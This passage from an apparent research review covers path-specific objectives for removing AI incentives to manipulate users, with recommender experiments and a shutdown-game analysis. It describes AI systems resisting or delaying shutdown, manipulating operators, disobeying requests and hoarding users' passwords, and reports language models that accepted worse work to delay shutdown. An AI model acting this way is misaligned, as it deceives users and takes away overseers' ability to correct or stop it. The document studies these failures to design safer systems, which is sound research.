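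Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, had reached a similar result with a different method. They imagine that the news of a changed action is sent along only one path, and they calculate what happens with a fresh, independent copy of all the chance factors. The effect they define is identifiable with or without a recanting witness. They also object that, under the older definition, adding a variable to the graph can make an effect unidentifiable, although more information should help. But adding the variable also lets a researcher ask about a narrower path, and that question may be harder to answer.

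These new effects can differ from the original one. In the front-page example, one path runs from the page to what people read, and from there to the utility. Under the original definition, the effect along this path is 0 in the no-effect model and −1 in the swap model. The recanting-twin effect is 0 in both, because a random person's preference matches what the user reads half the time under either page. With the bonus of 0.5 added, an agent trained on the redefined effect would always choose the new page, whereas an agent trained on the original effect would reject it if the swap model were true.

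Wu and colleagues insist on this difference in their definition. They write that when the witness appears twice in a nested counterfactual, both appearances must be the same individual's value, because independent draws would lose what is particular to that individual.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, measured how often the two definitions disagree. They simulated a treatment that affects an outcome along four paths, two of which involve a recanting witness, and varied the strength of the main influences. The table gives their results for a continuous mediator, which corresponds to opinion here.

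| Witness | Outcome | Settings where the ranking of paths differs | Opposite sign, path through witness only | Opposite sign, path through witness and mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

An opposite sign means one definition counts a path as helpful and the other as harmful. These percentages don't show how often this would happen in practice, because Le and colleagues didn't choose their settings to match any real application. When the witness and the outcome were both binary, the effects with opposite signs usually differed by less than 0.05. Disagreement over ranking became more common as the correlation between a person's two values of the witness became more negative. No experiment can reveal this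 correlation, which reaches its extreme of −1 in the swap model.

Le and colleagues also offer a partial check of whether the definitions differ. Under both definitions, experiments can determine the total effect of the two paths that involve the witness. If the totals differ, the definitions must give different effects for at least one of the paths. The definitions can still differ when the totals are equal. In the swap model, both totals are 0, but the definitions differ by 1 on the path through reading.

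Designers have more freedom here than doctors, who want to know how a drug works, because designers are choosing an objective. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even inaccurate estimates of the delicate state remove the incentive from the model used in training, as long as the action doesn't affect those estimates. Their procedure for the policy baseline draws the delicate state from its distribution under a trusted policy, given the present state. If that draw is independent of what happens to the real user, the procedure already resembles the redefined effects.

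This makes the redefined effects a reasonable practical choice, but they weaken the protection. In the swap model, the new page gets its full utility only because it changes what people prefer. If preferences had stayed the same, everyone would have been reading the section they liked less. An agent trained on the redefined effect would still choose that page, as an ordinary agent would.

### Inferring preferences from clicks

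All these methods, including the redefined effects, need data on how people's opinions or preferences develop and how these affect their clicks. Platforms record what they show people and what people click. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 to penalise recommenders for moving users away from "safe shifts", also worked out how to estimate preferences from such records.

They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and an item as another list, $x_t$. The value of the item to the user is $u_t^T x_t$, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The recommender shows a slate, or list of items, and the user picks one. The estimation then has three steps:

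1. Assume a choice model, which gives the probability that a user with certain preferences picks each item on a slate.
2. Train a neural network on past slates and choices to output a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. The network never sees the true preferences. Training rewards it for preferences that, put through the choice model, make the user's actual next choice likely.
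3. To predict the effect of a new recommender, take its next slate, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop.

The result depends heavily on the assumption in the first step. Suppose a user picks a political story over a cooking story 80% of the time, and the political story is always at the top. If people choose purely by taste, this user strongly prefers politics. But if people click the top story 60% of the time without thinking, and choose by taste otherwise, a user with no preference would produce the same clicks, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An analyst who wrongly assumed that people choose purely by taste could then conclude that a recommender had changed what users want, when it had only moved political stories to the top.

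The forecasts also require the network to predict how users would react to slates unlike those in the records. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have used enough different recommenders to make this possible.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. The network predicted the changes almost as well as a method that knew the true rules. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. With a random recommender, which they used to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

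To score these changes, they ask how much less users would value the items they chose if they had kept to the safe shifts:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(u_t - v_t)^T x_t\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the item a user chose under the recommender being tested, $u_t$ is their preferences under that recommender, and $v_t$ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shifts. On this measure, the recommender trained by reinforcement learning was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for unsafe shifts. Valuing $x_t$ by $v_t$ combines a choice from one world with preferences from another, so the measure is a nested counterfactual. Carroll and colleagues could compare their estimates with the truth because they had written the rules their simulated users followed, but a platform couldn't make that comparison for its real users.

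### What field experiments have measured

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Large experiments have since shown that feeds and chatbots can change political attitudes, but these experiments measure average effects over limited periods.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users, without the platform's help, for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. This shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

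An average change of 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that a tenth of people moved by 20 and the rest not at all. People could also have moved in opposite directions, as in the swap model. A ten-day experiment also doesn't show what effect years of such a feed would have.

In a longer experiment in 2023, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative, including views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. It had no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions.

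The researchers attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A team that estimates its default by turning a recommender off for a few weeks may therefore measure users whom the recommender has already changed.

The list of followed accounts is also a plausible recanting witness. It affects what people click, and it also affects their opinions, which may in turn change what they click. Evaluating a path-specific objective that permits the first route and forbids the second would require knowing whom each user would have followed under both feeds.

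Chatbots can have larger immediate effects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message by the same model. Combining the most persuasive methods produced an estimated shift of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

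This experiment shows what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade a person who has agreed to talk. It doesn't show how far a model trained for engagement would change people's opinions in order to keep them engaged, or what happens after many conversations over several years.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would provide much less detail than training requires. The objective needs a score for each post and each type of user, while the ten-day experiment measured the combined effect of everything that changed in a feed. Suppose that effect came equally from 1,000 posts. Measuring one post's effect with the same relative precision would take a million times as many participants, or more than a billion people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A team would have to estimate the effects of single posts with a model like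 the one Carroll and colleagues trained, and use field experiments to check whether those estimates add up to the measured total.

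## Does removing an incentive stop the influence?

Even if the team solves its measurement problems and trains a recommender on a path-specific objective, the posts it shows will still change users' opinions. Whether users end up better off depends on stability, the assumption that influence is unlikely to do harm when the system has no incentive to exert it.

### Not trying to change something and not changing it

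A system trained with an impact measure tries to avoid changing people's preferences, whereas one trained on a path-specific objective merely doesn't try to change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider the second often preferable, because people should be able to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be similar, since most people can think for themselves while many influences pull them in different directions.

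The distinction in computer security between preventing accidents and stopping attackers also applies to path-specific objectives. Making programmers type "Delete my_repo" before they delete a code repository prevents slips but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps with both. Path-specific objectives are best suited to protecting things that are already safe from slips but not from attackers.

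Comparing a recommender that has no incentive to change opinions to someone fumbling with a puzzle box makes the recommender look safer than it is. The person presses the box at random, but the recommender still chooses its posts carefully to get clicks. The posts have the same effect on the user whatever the reason for choosing them.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 available posts would radicalise a certain user. A recommender that chose at random would show one of them 1% of the time. But if those 10 are among the 20 posts the user is most likely to click, given their present opinions, a recommender that chose at random from the 20 would show one of the 10 half the time. Stability therefore depends on how much the posts people want overlap with the posts that harm them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

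### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks act as recommenders. At each step, the simulation draws some users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a recommender picks a type of article for each. A click earns the recommender 1 point and makes that type of user more loyal. Seeing an article also makes users more interested in its topic, whether or not they click.

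The networks learn from users' clicks in the ordinary way. Every 10 steps, the training program also replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This second process rewards changing users' preferences, because a recommender scores better when its users have become more predictable, and the program is then more likely to copy it.

The path-specific version changes the score that decides which recommenders to copy. It estimates how well each would have done if users' preferences had followed one of three baselines:

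- *Fixed state.* Preferences stay as they were at the start.
- *Policy baseline.* Preferences develop as they would have under random recommendations.
- *State baseline.* At each step, every type of user becomes slightly fonder of its favourite topic.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. All three baselines reduced the change in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. The recommenders remained about as accurate as before. Users' loyalty also changed about as much as before, as intended, because loyalty was not protected. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

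But preferences still drifted under every baseline. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because in this simulation people always become more interested in what they see.

Accurate recommendations speed up the drift by showing people the same topics repeatedly. Suppose a user's interest starts at 0.6 in politics and 0.4 in cooking. Each article adds 0.1 to the interest in its topic, and after ten articles we rescale the two numbers so that they add up to 1. An accurate recommender that always shows the user's favourite topic raises politics to 1.6 and leaves cooking at 0.4, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. A random recommender that shows five articles on each topic raises them to 1.1 and 0.9, which rescale to 0.55 and 0.45. The accurate recommender shifts the user's interests by 0.2 and the random one by 0.05, though neither is designed to change them.

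A second method, "context swapping", has the same problem. Krueger and colleagues proposed it to weaken the incentive by moving recommenders between separate groups of simulated users, so that they benefit less from changing any one group. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it, the recommenders learned more slowly at first and users' preferences drifted less. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more than without it.

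This simulation shows that removing an incentive can leave a good deal of influence behind. It gives little evidence of how much would remain with real users, because Krueger and colleagues assumed that interest always rises with exposure, whereas real people also get bored. They based this assumption on the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a fake news story makes people think it more accurate.

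### A proxy for the protected variable

Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would have got if users' opinions had not changed. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected in 2021 that a system trained this way may behave exactly as though it were still manipulating people. Farquhar and colleagues relate stability to this objection.

In their example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys a weapon. New players know that a longsword is as good as a flashier, more expensive sword. But a player who loses to someone with the flashy sword comes to overrate it and buys it. An ordinary system therefore picks opponents who carry the flashy sword.

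The proposal works in this case. The system predicts what the player would buy if they still ranked the swords equally, which is the cheaper longsword whichever opponent the system picks. It therefore has no incentive to pick the opponent with the flashy sword.

In another version of the example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as good as the longsword but takes different skills. Losing to a mace makes players overrate maces and also teaches them how to use one. Their ranking and knowledge of the weapons always change together. The table uses invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

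| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Spending if ranking decides | Spending if knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Weapons equal | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Weapons equal | 5 | 20 |

The first two rows happen all the time, and both explanations fit them perfectly. The objective depends on the third row, which never happens. If the system has learned that knowledge determines what people buy, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction. It predicts earning 20 from a mace-wielding opponent and 5 from the other, so it still picks the mace.

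One of Armstrong and Gorman's two claims is that the data do not determine the prediction that the objective needs. An experiment could determine it if it could change only the ranking or only the knowledge. For example, the game could show players who had just lost to a mace statistics proving that the weapons are equal, and record what they bought. The problem is therefore easier than that of the recanting witness, which no experiment can solve.

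The other claim is that the prediction concerns a very unlikely world, which can make it unreliable even when the data include a few examples of that world. Suppose one player in 1,000 loses to a mace and still ranks the weapons equally. Armstrong and Gorman imagine this player as an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system now has an example of the third row, but it will base its predictions for every player on this artist's tastes. More data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in those predictions.

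### What the replies establish

Everitt accepted that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. But he said the concept is meant to identify an agent's instrumental goals, the things it would influence as a means to utility. To make this clearer, he and his colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive".

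Armstrong thought the term "side effect" understated the danger, because it suggests something haphazard, while the system in the mace example picks the manipulative opponent every time. Everitt granted that there might be subtleties here.

The researcher Koen Holtman defended the construction by describing what it achieves. In his example, a recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and a user who doesn't click the link to the next post leaves the site. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post.

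Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the user's opinion of pandas stayed the same, the panda posts would get only about 0.66 clicks. The modified recommender uses this lower estimate, so it shows cats instead of showing pandas to change the user's tastes.

Holtman also pointed out that a recommender can only choose from the posts it has. If all of them change people's opinions, the user's opinions will change whatever the recommender's objective is. He therefore prefers to say that such methods "suppress" an incentive.

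For the mace example, he suggested protecting the player's knowledge as well as their ranking. The system would then predict purchases as if both were unchanged, and the choice of opponent could no longer raise spending through either. This also partly solves the problem of unlikely worlds, because a player with the original ranking and the original knowledge isn't strange.

The drawback is that the game can no longer gain by teaching players useful skills. Holtman expects that if a team kept finding and protecting such variables, the system would become less and less able to raise spending, and choosing opponents at random would be simpler. A recommender has the same problem if loyalty and opinion change together, because protecting loyalty as well as opinion would remove the one thing the team wanted the recommender to pursue.

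Everitt's reply successfully defends the definition. If the system's model has no path from ranking to spending, the system isn't using the ranking as a means, and the definition gives the right answer. But the players still end up overrating the mace, so the objection still shows that a system can satisfy the definition and influence players anyway.

A team can also check for the fault directly by changing only the protected variable in the system's predictor and seeing whether the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same, either the variable has no effect on the reward or the predictor is relying on a proxy. In the second case, the path-specific objective provides no protection.

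### Feedback loops

Side effects can also accumulate. A recommender shows a user what they like, the user comes to like it more, and the recommender shows them more of it. Ward and colleagues say that path-specific objectives don't address echo chambers and filter bubbles. They suggest combining these objectives with other methods, but warn that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

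*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models such a feedback loop mathematically. Its simulation represents a user's interest in each item as a number. At an interest of 1 the user clicks with probability 0.73, and at −1 with probability 0.27. If the interest rises slightly after each click and falls by the same amount each time the user doesn't click, positive interests tend to grow and negative ones tend to become more negative. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item shown repeatedly will eventually move arbitrarily far from its starting value.

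They compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. From the fastest drift to the slowest, they were:

1. a recommender that knows which items reinforce interest most strongly and always shows those, which also gets the most clicks in the long run
2. a recommender that knows the user's present interests exactly and shows the favourites
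3. Thompson sampling, which learns from clicks and tries uncertain items at random
4. an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which learns from clicks and gives priority to items it has rarely shown
5. a recommender that chooses at random.

The first recommender behaves like one with an incentive to change its users. The second bases its recommendations on users' current interests, without planning to change them, yet it still caused faster drift than everything except the first. A path-specific objective might turn the first recommender into something like the second, which would help but leave the feedback loop in place.

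Jiang and colleagues propose remedies that limit repeated exposure. One is random exploration, although this can backfire by helping a recommender discover the items that reinforce interest most. Another is to keep adding new items, so that their number grows at least in proportion to time and no item has to appear indefinitely. A team could combine either remedy with a path-specific objective, since neither gives the recommender an incentive to resist changes in its users.

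Chatbots can create similar loops. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who is trying to discover a pattern and tells a chatbot their guess. The chatbot replies with examples generated from that guess, and the person mistakes them for independent evidence. For example, someone who guesses that a rule allows only even numbers might get "8, 10, 12" in reply. They become more confident, although they have learned nothing about the real rule. The chatbot can influence beliefs without any incentive to do so, because it only has to match its examples to whatever the person says.

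*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot chooses the information that will most increase their belief in it. Over many rounds the user can become almost certain of something false, even though the chatbot has no goal of convincing them of a particular view. The chatbot still has an incentive to influence the user's belief, because it maximises their belief in the stated opinion in each round. A path-specific objective that held the belief fixed would remove its reason for choosing flattering evidence. Some feedback loops that look like side effects therefore involve an incentive that designers could remove.

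A loop can also start outside the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour. As an unintended result, the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The experiment measured engagement, not opinions, but it shows that a short disturbance can have lasting effects once a recommender has trained on it.

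### What would count as evidence of stability?

Nobody can prove stability in general. If a state is manipulable, some sequence of actions would harm it, and a system could choose that sequence for an innocent reason. One harmful example shows that a state is unstable, but evidence of stability applies only to the kinds of system, people and period tested. Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

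They consider the assumption most reasonable for things engineers can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The case for the code is stronger because engineers can restrict access to it. Whether political preferences withstand pressure has to be tested on people, and the results so far are mixed.

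Some experiments suggest that people's views are stable. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people more partisan recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and detected no polarising effect. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

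A much longer test also found small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' normal rankings with five alternatives, four of which they had designed to reduce polarisation. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. If feeds designed to change an attitude move it so little in six months, feeds that change it by accident may also have small effects. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect that the platforms themselves could produce a larger effect.

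The answer also depends on which opinions researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues found that X users shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views on policy and current events. A team that measured only party identification and hostility between the parties would have missed this shift and concluded that its users' politics were stable.

None of these experiments tested a recommender trained to have no incentive to influence users' opinions. The most direct test would randomly assign users to an ordinary recommender, a path-specific one or a simple default feed, and follow them for many months while both recommenders kept learning. Comparing users' opinions under the two recommenders would show what removing the incentive had achieved, and comparing opinions under the path-specific recommender and the default feed would show how much influence remained.

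The team would also have to check for large changes in a few users, which an average can hide.

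## Is it enough to know that an incentive exists?

A team that finds an incentive still has to decide whether it matters. Suppose polarised users click the political post with probability 0.51 and moderate users with probability 0.509, while everyone clicks the apolitical post with probability 0.5. The recommender shows the political post, which polarises the user, and gets a click with probability 0.51. If the user's opinion had stayed as it would have been after the apolitical post, the probability would be 0.509. These differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the recommender would show the political post even if opinions never changed, so a path-specific objective would not change its behaviour.

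The table compares this case with three others. All four have the same causal graph and an incentive on opinion.

| Political post: clicks from polarised users | Political post: clicks from moderate users | Clicks gained through opinion | Best post | Best post if opinion stayed moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Political | Apolitical |
| 0.51 | 0.509 | 0.001 | Political | Political |
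| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.002 | Political | Apolitical |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Political | Political |

The last row is the earlier example in which polarising users reduces the recommender's clicks. The third row shows that a small incentive can change what the system does if the alternatives are nearly tied. A team therefore needs to know both how much utility passes through a variable and whether that is enough to change the system's choice.

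Carey's definition of intent picks out the first and third rows. An agent has "subtractive intent" to influence a variable if its policy would do no better than some worse policy once the variable was set to the value it would have under that worse policy. (Strictly, the variable must belong to a smallest set with this effect.) With the original numbers, holding opinion at moderate lowers the political post's score to 0.4, below the apolitical post's 0.5, so the recommender intends to influence opinion. In the second row the score falls only to 0.509, so the recommender doesn't intend to influence opinion.

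An older definition, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, reverses the comparison. The agent intends the influence if the worse policy would perform as well as the agent's own once it had the same effect on the variable. By this test, the original recommender does not intend to polarise anyone, because even a polarised user clicks the apolitical post with probability only 0.5. The two definitions therefore disagree about the standard example. A graph can't resolve the disagreement, since Carey proves that both definitions have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive.

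### Responding to an instruction without obeying it

The problem is worse for shutdown, where designers want a particular response. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot that half of its users want to keep talking to. A user gets 1 if the chatbot continues and they want it to, -1 if it continues and they don't, and 0 if it shuts down. The chatbot can also manipulate users into requesting the opposite of what they want.

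Suppose the designers reward the chatbot with the user's own utility, and the chatbot learns what the user wants only from the request. One optimal policy is to leave the user alone and do what they ask, which scores 0.5 on average. Another is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so this also scores 0.5.

Every optimal policy responds to the request, so there is a response incentive on the request. Yet one of those policies disobeys every instruction it receives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can show only whether there is some response or none, and they leave to future work the question of when an agent responds appropriately.

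### The shutdown game

Carey and Everitt model the general problem as a structural causal influence model with two decisions, which Carey's thesis calls a shutdown game. The AI first makes a decision, $D_1$, which may affect the human's request, $H$, where $H=0$ is a request to shut down. It then decides whether to comply ($D_2$). $S=0$ means that the system and any other agents it has created have shut down, and $U$ is the human's utility. Keeping $D_2$ separate from $S$ allows for a system that tries to comply but has already made copies of itself that keep running.

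They define three conditions on a policy:

- *Obedience.* $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$. If someone sets the request to "shut down", the system always shuts down.
- *Vigilance.* The human requests shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with the system off, given what they can observe, $\mathbf{pa}^H$. In symbols, if $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathbf{pa}^H]$, then $H=0$. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
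- *Caution.* $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$. Shutting the system down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When the human would be better off with the system off, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the human gets what shutdown would give. In all other situations, letting the system run is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

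The guarantee can fail if any one condition fails. For example, a chatbot without caution might make itself the only holder of every user's passwords, so that each user would lose 3 by shutting it down and 2 by leaving it on.

| What the chatbot does | Obedient | User vigilant | Cautious | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Leaves the user alone and does the opposite of the request | No | Yes | Yes | −0.5 |
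| Manipulates the user and obeys | Yes | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| Takes over the passwords and would obey | Yes | Yes | No | −2 |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of the request | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

A vigilant user in the fourth row never asks for shutdown, because shutdown would make things worse. The last row shows that a disobedient system can still benefit its user. That system counts as preserving vigilance only because it always does what the user wants, so the user has nothing to correct.

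The policy loses that benefit if the manipulation doesn't work on a particular user. It then continues exactly when the user wants it to stop, and scores −0.5. Carey and Everitt also consider a user who comes to care only about having their instructions followed, for whom the policy scores −1. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that keeps them vigilant, the human would do at least as well as under shutdown.

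The conditions still allow some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall with it running.

### What the indifference methods achieve

Utility indifference, the oldest method for this problem, gives the agent a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. Let $R^N$ be the reward for its normal task. At $D_1$, the agent then maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, as though no shutdown request could arrive. It has no instrumental control incentive on the request.

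With a large enough penalty for disobeying, this agent shuts down on request if it still can. But it plans as if nobody will ask, so it has no reason to keep shutdown possible. It may let a shutdown mechanism break or create other agents that won't stop. To prove that utility indifference gives obedience, Carey and Everitt have to assume that the agent's earlier actions leave shutdown possible. Even then, the proof covers only requests that actually occur under the policy, not every request someone might impose.

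Causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor, fixes this. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)],$$

where $R^S$ rewards shutting down. It prepares for both instructions but ignores its own effect on which one arrives, so this is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from $D_1$ to $H$. If an obedient policy exists and the penalty for disobedience is large enough, the agent obeys fully and avoids creating agents that would prevent shutdown.

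Neither method ensures vigilance or caution, and the proofs have to assume both. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating a human operator increases the AI's normal reward even when the request stays fixed. Both kinds of agent therefore manipulate the operator, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown. The agents obey every request they get, but the operator's average utility is −0.25, which is lower than the utility of shutdown. This is the stability problem again, since the damage to the operator's judgement is a side effect.

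Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward subject to all three conditions, which gives the guarantee whenever some policy can meet them. But checking vigilance and caution requires the human's utility function, and designers who had that function could train the system to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as keeping the human informed by having AI advisers debate a plan, and encouraging caution by penalising large or irreversible effects. They don't expect all such methods to achieve vigilance with probability 1.

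### Training neutrality about shutdown

Another approach changes the agent's preferences about when shutdown happens. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under assumptions such as transitive preferences and planning by backward induction, an agent will choose to prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will cause shutdown if it expects to do more good by being off.

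*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) avoids the theorem by dropping another of its assumptions, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. They want an agent to have preferences only between courses of action that end at the same time. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

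To train this, they run the agent through the same environment many times and pay less for lengths of run that it has chosen often. In run $i$ of a series, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{N-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one first, choosing it again multiplies the second run's reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in either case.

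They tested the reward in a small grid with coins and a button that delays shutdown. Ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time. The table below uses two measures. Neutrality is how random the agent's choice of length is, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split between two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

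| Agent in the example grid | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reward for varying the length | 0.995 | 0.900 |

This success wouldn't show up in a causal graph. The reward depends on the length of the run, so a path still leads from pressing the button through the length to the reward. The graph therefore still admits an instrumental control incentive on the length. Training works by balancing the rewards so that neither length yields more reward than the other. The balance doesn't have to be exact. When the researchers stopped equalising the rewards, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other.

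These agents were lookup tables trained and tested in the same grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models, and tested both on cases not seen in training. In new grids, neutrality rose from 0 to about 0.75, and the networks were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suggest that random choice prevented overfitting.

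They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about when to finish a task. On new questions of this kind, both models split their choices almost evenly between short and long runs.

In a harder test, the models could give up some quality in their work to make a late shutdown more likely. In one question, a model is drafting a speech. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft scoring 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised the expected score would do it. A neutral model would refuse, because the draft would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

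| Model | Average probability of paying | Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

The last column makes the result look better than it is. A model that samples its answers would still accept worse work to influence shutdown in about three in ten cases for Qwen and nearly a quarter for Llama, whereas a fully neutral agent never would. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so didn't harm the work or even improved it, so it had partly learned to avoid the topic. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to delay shutdown 91% of the time before training and 47% after.

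Neutrality also addresses only some of the shutdown game's requirements. It is meant to stop an agent from giving something up to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't make the agent keep anyone informed or ensure that shutdown is harmless.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the approach can reduce performance and doesn't fully ensure that an agent accepts correction. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Each action earns the reward it would have earned if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts.

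Suppose an agent is heading for a target, and a tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request. With invented numbers, going straight there and refusing requests is worth 10, stopping first to press a button that blocks requests is worth 8, and going straight there and accepting requests is worth 5. If the designers only ban refusal, the agent presses the button. Under Hudson's reward, with a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting scores 10.1, and pressing the button scores at most 8.1. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, before any update can arrive, so the reward gives it no incentive to influence updates.

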